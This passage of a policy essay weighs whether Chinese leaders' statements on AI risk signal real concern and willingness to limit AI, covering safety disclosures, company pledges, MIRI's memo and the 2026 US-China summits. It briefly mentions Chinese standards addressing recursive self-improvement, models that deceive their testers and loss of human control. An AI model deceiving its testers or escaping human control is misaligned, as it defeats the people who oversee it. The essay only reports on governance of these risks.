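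If companies test for these dangers, they seldom publish the results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those had results at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 models. The 3.6% figure somewhat overstates the problem, because it counts minor models and models from 2021 equally with the most capable recent ones. Companies may also have run tests in private. Still, the count suggests that no rule required them to publish.

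The same Concordia AI newsletter noted in September that the developer Z.AI was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. A company can stage a release out of its own caution or for commercial reasons, so this is much weaker evidence about the state than a delay ordered by regulators, which would be the kind of sacrifice that could persuade a sceptic.

The online essay *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* argues that American leaders won't take Chinese speeches on safety seriously while China's leading AI companies have worse safety and transparency practices than even xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Those leaders might think differently if China passed binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Neither the agent guidelines nor the voluntary assessments would meet that standard.

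### Did the companies keep their promises?

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, signed a pledge organised by an industry alliance under CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more transparent about them, protect data and infrastructure, and advance research on frontier safety. AI Frontiers noted that the text closely mirrors the commitments that developers from several countries made at the Seoul AI summit. The summit was in May 2024, so the pledge's template predates the plenum clause.

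The alliance and CnAISDA presented an updated version in July 2025. Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote that some important companies, notably DeepSeek, were "conspicuously absent" from this second round. They added that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

In a correction beneath the article, a reader called it "highly misleading". The reader said the supposed second round was the alliance's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet. The reader added that DeepSeek and other major companies had just disclosed how they had carried out the first set of promises, seven months after making them, and linked to a CAICT website as proof.

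Concordia AI's account of the July event, written before the dispute, partly supports each side. Concordia AI says the website showed five new signatories, including the phone maker Honor and the telecoms company ZTE, joining the original 17. DeepSeek was one of those 17, so its absence from the July event is poor evidence that it had backed out, and the reader seems to be right on this point. But Concordia AI also calls the July text an updated set of commitments. The text revises a promise on frontier risks and adds one on international exchanges, so it is more than a work plan.

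The more important disagreement is over whether the companies kept their promises, and here the reader claimed too much. The website summarises 43 common practices, which Concordia AI found "relatively generic" and of little use for learning what any one company does. Such a list shows that CAICT asked companies about their work and that they answered, but not that DeepSeek tested a particular model for a particular danger. SemiAnalysis's figures, which include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, give outsiders little more evidence.

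Full compliance would not have guaranteed much protection against catastrophe either. The July version added a promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields" but did not define the term, so signatories could interpret it to mean biological weapons or something much less serious. The July version also dropped the earlier references to agents and to robots and other physical AI systems.

### The two sets of predictions

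By December 2026 the concern reading's main predictions had not come true. China had no known compulsory test for catastrophic risk, no testing institute like Britain's and no AI law. The strongest binding measure of the period covered AI companions. This record weakens the prediction that regulation would come early more than the prediction that it would come eventually, because the Central Committee gave itself until 2029.

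The development-first reading was more accurate, though its predictions were easier to get right. Its supporters correctly predicted voluntary commitments, promotion of AI and a focus on familiar harms. Their reading did not lead anyone to expect that a state-backed laboratory would publish red lines for self-replicating AI, or that the regulator itself would raise loss of control. They can reply that neither step has yet burdened the industry much.

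Few of the measures clearly came from either statement. The emergency guidelines match Xi's speech most closely, and the white paper and Article 20 repeat the plenum's language. Most of the others have older origins or more immediate causes.

| Outcome | Binds developers? | Addresses catastrophic risk? | Link to the two statements | Prediction it fits better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA, February 2025 | No | In its aims; it runs no tests | Plans date from after the 2023 summit | Development-first |
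| National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Mainly directs officials | Not specifically | Plausible link to the plenum; predates the session | Either |
| TC260 emergency guidelines, September 2025 | Guidance, with incident reporting | Only brief mention of hacking | Good match with the session | Either |
| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20, October 2025 | No new duties | No | Echoes both | Development-first |
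| Comprehensive AI law | Does not exist yet | Unknown | In official plans since 2023 | Development-first so far |
| Five-Year Plan follow-up, November 2026 | Not yet | Unknown | Resembles Xi's call for laws and ethical guidelines | Either |
| AI companion rules, spring 2026 | Yes | No | None apparent | Development-first |
| AI agent guidelines, May 2026 | Guidance | Partly, through human control of agents | Followed the spread of agents | Concern, weakly |
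| State benchmark and CAICT assessments, 2026 | No known release requirement | Known concerns are mostly ordinary | Possible link to the plenum | Development-first |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory framework, July 2025 | No | Yes | Underlying idea predates the plenum | Concern, weakly |
| Company commitments, 2024–25 | No | Vaguely | Modelled on the Seoul commitments | Development-first |
| World AI Cooperation Organization, ratified November 2026 | No | Not among its stated aims | Matches Xi's paragraph on cooperation | Development-first |

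## Whether concern about AI risk implies restraint

By December 2026, China had done little to make its AI developers guard against catastrophe. Leaders who fear AI may still not restrain it, because their decision also depends on what else they fear and what they expect their rivals to do. So this record doesn't prove that China's leaders were never afraid, though supporters of the development-first reading may take it as proof.

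### Three meanings of "development first"

People who say that China puts development first may be making any of three claims:

- Growth outranks safety. When the two conflict, the leaders choose growth.
- Safety serves growth. The leaders want safety measures because accidents and public distrust would hold back the economy.
- The safety talk is insincere. The leaders don't believe what they say about AI's dangers, or don't intend to act on it.

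Only the claim that the leaders are insincere contradicts the view that they fear a catastrophe. A leader who values safety purely for the sake of growth still has a strong reason to prevent mass death, because it would badly damage growth.

A leader who ranks growth above safety can still fear AI. Sheehan heard a saying from Chinese policy advisers: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". Taken literally, this is a judgement about which danger is greatest, although it sounds like a dismissal of safety. Someone who believes that a backward China would be at the mercy of stronger countries can also believe that uncontrolled AI is a serious danger, but a smaller or more distant one.

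A government can fear AI and still develop it at full speed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a Chinese leader believes that if both China and the United States develop AI as fast as they can, there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 30% chance that China falls permanently behind. If China alone slows down, the chance of catastrophe drops only to 4%, because American companies carry on, while the chance of falling behind doubles to 60%. Slowing down alone makes sense only if a catastrophe is more than 30 times as bad as falling behind. If both countries slow down, the chance of catastrophe drops to 2% and the chance of falling behind stays at 30%. A leader who considered a catastrophe 20 times as bad would therefore refuse to slow down alone but could gain from slowing down together, provided that the Americans kept their word and the lost growth didn't outweigh the reduced risk.

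Until someone offered a credible deal, this leader would act much like one who did not fear AI. The two would differ mainly in whether they took precautions that would barely slow innovation. Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that China's existing requirements to register and test models have not dramatically slowed innovation. Adding tests for catastrophic risks would probably not slow it much either. The lack of any known requirement to test for those risks is therefore better evidence of low concern than the lack of a slowdown.

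China does not always put growth first. Julian Gewirtz, a former China director on the US National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that officials at first left internet companies alone as long as they censored their users. Once the Party saw wider financial, social and political risks, it cracked down on the whole sector. Gewirtz expected something similar with AI. Regulators had also stopped Chinese laboratories from buying Nvidia chips they wanted, because relying on those chips would give Washington leverage. This restriction probably slows Chinese AI, but its purpose is self-reliance rather than safety.

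Xi has also urged restraint for economic reasons. In July 2025, three months after the study session, he asked a conference on cities whether every province should be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, connects the question with worries about duplicated projects, overcapacity and bad debts. If some provinces then cut their AI spending, an outsider could easily mistake cost-cutting for fear of the technology. Fu also thinks Xi might press ahead anyway as competition with Washington intensifies.

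Johanna Costigan's 2025 contribution to DigiChina is consistent with a leadership that is worried about AI but unwilling to stop developing it. She thought policymakers tacitly favoured AGI, provided that it had "economic utility and basic safety mechanisms". She was responding to the common assumption that China won't build AGI because the Party would never allow an intelligence it couldn't control. On her view, development continues once a system meets a minimum safety standard. That could still lead to restraint if nobody knew how to meet the standard. But neither the plenum's drafters nor Xi said what the standard was, and a government in a hurry might set it low.

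### The argument for an agreement

Some readers of Xi's 2025 remarks have made exactly the assumption that Costigan rejected. One online commenter cited the remarks as a reason to stop thinking of AI as a race between the United States and China, since a state so attached to control would hardly want to doom its own country. Put as an argument for cooperation, the reasoning goes like this:

1. China's leaders are seriously concerned about catastrophic AI risk.
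2. Leaders with that concern would accept limits on their own country's AI if their rivals did the same.
3. The United States would accept such limits, and each country could check that the other was keeping to them.
4. Therefore an agreement to limit AI is possible.

Advocates who argue directly from concern about AI risk to agreement leave out the premise about the United States and verification. Scott Singer drew a much more modest conclusion in the DigiChina forum, that Xi's use of internationally developed language might open "narrow but viable pathways" to shared norms and standards. Two countries can share a testing standard without either slowing its AI development.

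The earlier sections show mixed evidence that the leaders are concerned. Even where Chinese officials pay attention to a risk, they may not have decided what to do about it. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that he had asked people involved in TC260's 2025 framework what its new language on misuse and loss of control meant. They said the subject was on the agenda, but they didn't yet know what they thought about it.

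Concerned leaders might also refuse limits for reasons unrelated to AI's dangers. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written in May 2026 by a participant in unofficial talks between the two countries, gives several. Many Chinese analysts find it hard to believe that American safety proposals are about mutual security while Washington is tightening chip controls. They worry that a later president or Congress would abandon a deal, or use China's concessions as evidence against China. A two-country arrangement would also be hard to reconcile with China's wish to speak for developing countries at the UN.

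Verification may be the hardest problem. Inspectors can count missiles, but to check what an AI model can do, they may need its training data, code and weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Some Chinese experts fear that joint testing would be used to collect intelligence on Chinese companies, so they would probably reject such deep inspection. Without it, each side would have to rely on promises it couldn't easily check.

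The two countries also worry about different things. In the same unofficial talks, American participants concentrated on catastrophic risks and loss of control, while the Chinese side was more interested in chip restrictions, content rules and copyright. In what he called a "half-baked take", Sheehan suggested on ChinaTalk that Chinese experts are more sceptical about terrorists using AI to make biological weapons because China doesn't see itself as a target of foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed, saying he could think of no regime more given to worst-case planning than Xi's, and that Chinese doubts were more about what AI could do. If Gewirtz is right, a convincing demonstration of the danger could change Chinese minds fairly quickly.

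Sheehan's own proposal, "AI safety in parallel", needs neither trust nor a binding agreement. The US and China would each reduce AI risks for their own national security, whatever the other did, and would exchange information about threats and testing methods. Sheehan would share a technique even with an adversary if it made models 25% safer and only 2% more capable. He would not loosen chip controls in exchange for Chinese safety measures, because he thinks a government that makes models safer only as a concession won't do it well. His proposal requires Chinese leaders to be concerned enough to test their own models, which takes much less concern than accepting a limit on them.

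### MIRI's promising signals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) revised its memo on promising signals from China twice in 2026. In each version, MIRI cites a list of statements as evidence of China's "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI".

One of the 11 items in the April version of the memo concerns the Third Plenum. There MIRI quoted The Economist's account instead of the Resolution, and included the magazine's judgement that Xi had sent his "clearest signal yet" of taking the doomers seriously. MIRI didn't mention that the signal was half a sentence long, or that other specialists read it more cautiously.

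In July, MIRI dropped the plenum item and put Xi's World AI Conference speech at the top of the list. It also added remarks by two Chinese scholars from a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders. This improved the evidence, because Xi's own words replaced a magazine's interpretation of a committee's text. But MIRI introduced the speech by saying Xi had "warned that AI could escape human control", which is more definite than his call for measures to "forestall loss of control". In October, MIRI removed that paraphrase and kept only the quotation. It also corrected the founding date of CnAISDA from June to February 2025, and added TC260's 2026 passages on recursive self-improvement and on models that deceive their testers.

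Xi's 2025 study session does not appear in any of the three versions. The omission is strange because "unprecedented risks and challenges" is stronger than much of what MIRI included. Without the plenum or the study session, the July list consisted largely of statements to foreigners: a vice premier at Davos, China's ambassador at the UN Security Council, Xi with President Biden, and the declaration from Britain's safety summit. A sceptic would find these statements the easiest to dismiss as diplomacy. In October, MIRI added the TC260 passages, which came from a document written mainly for Chinese readers.

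MIRI also left out what the same officials said about development, such as TC260's description of innovation as the "first priority". A memo about promising signals doesn't have to list unpromising ones, but readers need both to judge whether China would accept limits.

The statements support the claim that China is willing to talk, but they provide much less evidence about limits. Five of the 13 items in the October version are about scholars or CnAISDA, which scholars lead. Only one of the 13 records a specific limit that a Chinese leader accepted, Xi's agreement with Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That limit applies to a single use of AI and leaves both countries free to build models as powerful as they like. MIRI writes that China has consistently signalled willingness to engage since at least 2017. If so, that willingness can't be evidence that the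 leaders became more worried in 2024 or 2025.

### The argument that words cost nothing

Opponents of a slowdown can answer MIRI like this:

1. Statements about AI safety cost China nothing.
2. China gains from appearing responsible.
3. So the statements are no evidence that China would slow down.
4. If China won't slow down, the United States can't afford to.

People tend to make only parts of this argument, usually about China in general. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* attributes one part to unnamed critics, who say that Beijing will use safety talks as "a performative cover" for complaints about export controls. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, often heard people reason from "China won't slow down" to "we can't slow down". According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global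 Times, US House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. None of these versions relies on the plenum clause or Xi's 2025 remarks. The anonymous sceptic who dismissed the clause as performative comes closest to applying the argument to either text.

Talking about AI safety generally carries little risk for a government, but Beijing did not always see it that way. Gewirtz recalled that when the Biden administration tried to put AI safety on the leaders' agenda, China at first gave it "the cold shoulder", partly because it was unhappy about export controls. If such talk had always been risk-free and good for China's image, Beijing should have agreed at once. Gewirtz's account still supports the sceptics' view of the later statements, because by then Beijing had apparently concluded that it had little to lose.

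The benefit to China's image explains speeches at Davos and the UN much better than it explains the plenum clause, which the Central Committee addressed to its own officials.

Another online commenter made a testable version of the argument, claiming that China spoke of restraint because its companies were too far behind to build AGI, and that it would promise to lead the world into an AGI-filled future if they got close. By May 2026, several estimates collected by Geopolitechs put the leading Chinese models only about six to eight months behind American ones. Two months later, Xi spoke more explicitly about loss of control than he had before. His language had moved in the opposite direction to the commenter's prediction, although he still gave up nothing.

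Even if every Chinese statement were insincere, it wouldn't follow that the United States must keep racing. Sheehan told Thompson that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to race although both would be better off if neither did. But he doubted that superintelligence would give either country a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to disable the other's defences permanently. If the advantage from winning is smaller, a country loses less by slowing down. Martin Chorzempa, of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, added that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work in alignment and security. If they also follow American advances in capability, an American slowdown would slow them down too, at least for a while.

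### Is China trying to build AGI?

A government that is racing to build AGI would find it especially hard to accept limits. Matthew Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, made the fullest case that China is such a government. In Johnson's account, the goal moved from the background to the centre in stages:

- In 2017, the State Council included the theory of general AI among the research topics in its national AI plan.
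- In 2020, Beijing's city government and two ministries backed an institute for general AI under Zhu Songchun. In 2023, the city published measures to explore "new paths toward AGI", and other local governments held competitions with subsidies for the winners.
- On 21 April 2025, four days before the study session, Shanghai announced a programme covering five kinds of AGI research, including robotics and brain-inspired systems.
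- In August 2025, the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Johnson read Xi's 2025 remarks as the culmination of the first part of this process. Xi had told the Politburo to seize the initiative and "win the advantage" in AI, and had called for both breakthroughs in basic theory and wide deployment. Because the remarks came just after DeepSeek's success, Johnson saw them as a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as attainable. Johnson also argued that China need not choose between AGI and practical applications, because applications bring growth and political legitimacy now and support the research that might lead to AGI later.

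The local evidence is the strongest part of this case, because the cities of Beijing and Shanghai named AGI and set up programmes for it. The evidence about the national leadership is weaker. Xi didn't mention AGI in the readout, and Johnson took the term from the 2017 plan. Xi's words about winning the advantage could apply equally to chips or electric cars. Johnson wrote that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI" as a benchmark of modernisation, but the passages he quoted from its plan are about AI agents, scientific models and industrial upgrading. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", as it did in the Party's *100 Questions*.

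Kristy Loke read the same session as confirming that China's strategy was built on adopting AI. An article in The Wire China said that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI" and that most of its influential policy advisers did not think AGI was imminent. If the leaders agreed with them, they might have neglected catastrophic risk because they considered it distant, not because they didn't care about it.

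By September 2026, the companies' ambitions were clearer than the state's. Thompson cited leaked remarks in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that he was devoted to building AGI. Chorzempa thought Chinese companies were more committed to AGI than most people believed, and called himself an outlier for saying so. Sheehan, however, told Thompson that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan thought that China's political leaders, unlike American developers, do not fit each new event into a story about AGI approaching.

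Johnson's argument is more relevant to whether China will show restraint in pursuing AGI than to whether it fears AGI. A government could fear AGI and still pursue it, as some American companies do. Johnson expected China to keep frontier research "safe, reliable, and controllable", but took this to mean that the Party's priorities for internal security and military power would shape the research.

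### How China answered calls for a slowdown

In the summer of 2026, leading American developers themselves began to propose a slowdown, which gave Chinese officials something definite to respond to. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) compares the official response with the discussion among Chinese technologists and policy experts.

In June and July, Sam Altman of OpenAI, executives at Anthropic and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies said that safety might require deliberately slower development. Some media in China covered this, but the Chinese government made no official statement. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in favour of "pacing the frontier", the usual term for such a slowdown. He argued that America could slow down only as far as its lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, allowed.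 To protect that lead, he called for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on "distillation", in which a company trains its model on the outputs of someone else's model.

Within days, China's foreign ministry called the essay "fearmongering" and the Global Times called it a "Cold War script". Some observers concluded that China had rejected cooperation on safety altogether. Sheehan and Zhuang disagreed, because the official criticism was overwhelmingly about how Amodei described China and hardly touched on pacing. The government's earlier silence supports their reading. In June and July, it did not attack proposals for pacing that came without a plan to hold China back. But this does not show that officials approved of those proposals, which they may have ignored because they seemed unlikely to succeed.

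State media did not deny the risks. Two days after the essay, Chen Qingrui (2026) wrote in the Global Times article *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* that winning the race would not make shared AI risks disappear. Chen used this as a reason for Washington to stop treating AI as a contest, and did not suggest that Chinese companies should slow down.

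Outside the state media, Sheehan and Zhuang found scepticism about Amodei's motives and about whether a slowdown was feasible, which they thought resembled the American reaction. Some influential people in Chinese AI policy told them in private conversations that they were increasingly worried about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one possible response. This is the best evidence that anyone close to Chinese policymaking would consider a real limit. Outsiders can't check these conversations, though, and people who talk to American researchers may be more open to the idea than their colleagues. Sheehan and Zhuang added that the wider community was "in no way embracing pacing".

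### The 2026 summits

Official talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments started poorly. At the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side criticised American restrictions. People familiar with the meeting told Geopolitechs that the Chinese delegation leaned towards diplomats and general policy officials, and that the talks did not seriously address the most advanced models.

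Governments returned to the subject in spring 2026, after Anthropic showed that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. After a summit in Beijing in May, China and the United States agreed to set up a regular dialogue. Sheehan thought the American side was pushing for it. If so, China's agreement is weaker evidence of concern than a Chinese proposal would have been. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warned in June of an obstacle besides mistrust: neither government had institutions that combined the technical ability to evaluate models with authority over national security.

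*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the United States and China should discuss a slowdown at their September talks. Xi visited the White House on 24 September and told President Trump that the two countries had more reasons to cooperate on AI than to compete, and that they should prevent its misuse and keep it under human control, according to the Xinhua report in Guangming Online's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety. But Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) noted that both leaders had rebuffed American technology companies' calls for a slowdown.

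When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Advocates of an agreement therefore faced obstacles in Washington as well as in Beijing. Trump did say that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that China's account said they should keep AI "always under human control".

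China had used the phrase "always under human control" since 2023, and Stan (2026) had already put it in the headline of a report on the September talks. By November it was a stock phrase in Chinese diplomacy, so its use after the summit added little evidence about what the leaders feared. It also did not commit China to a limit on capability, because a developer could claim that its most powerful model was under human control and then build a stronger one.

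US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific understanding, saying Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other military decisions. But according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and neither government had explained how it would work. The leaders also left the summit without resolving their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Michelle Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).
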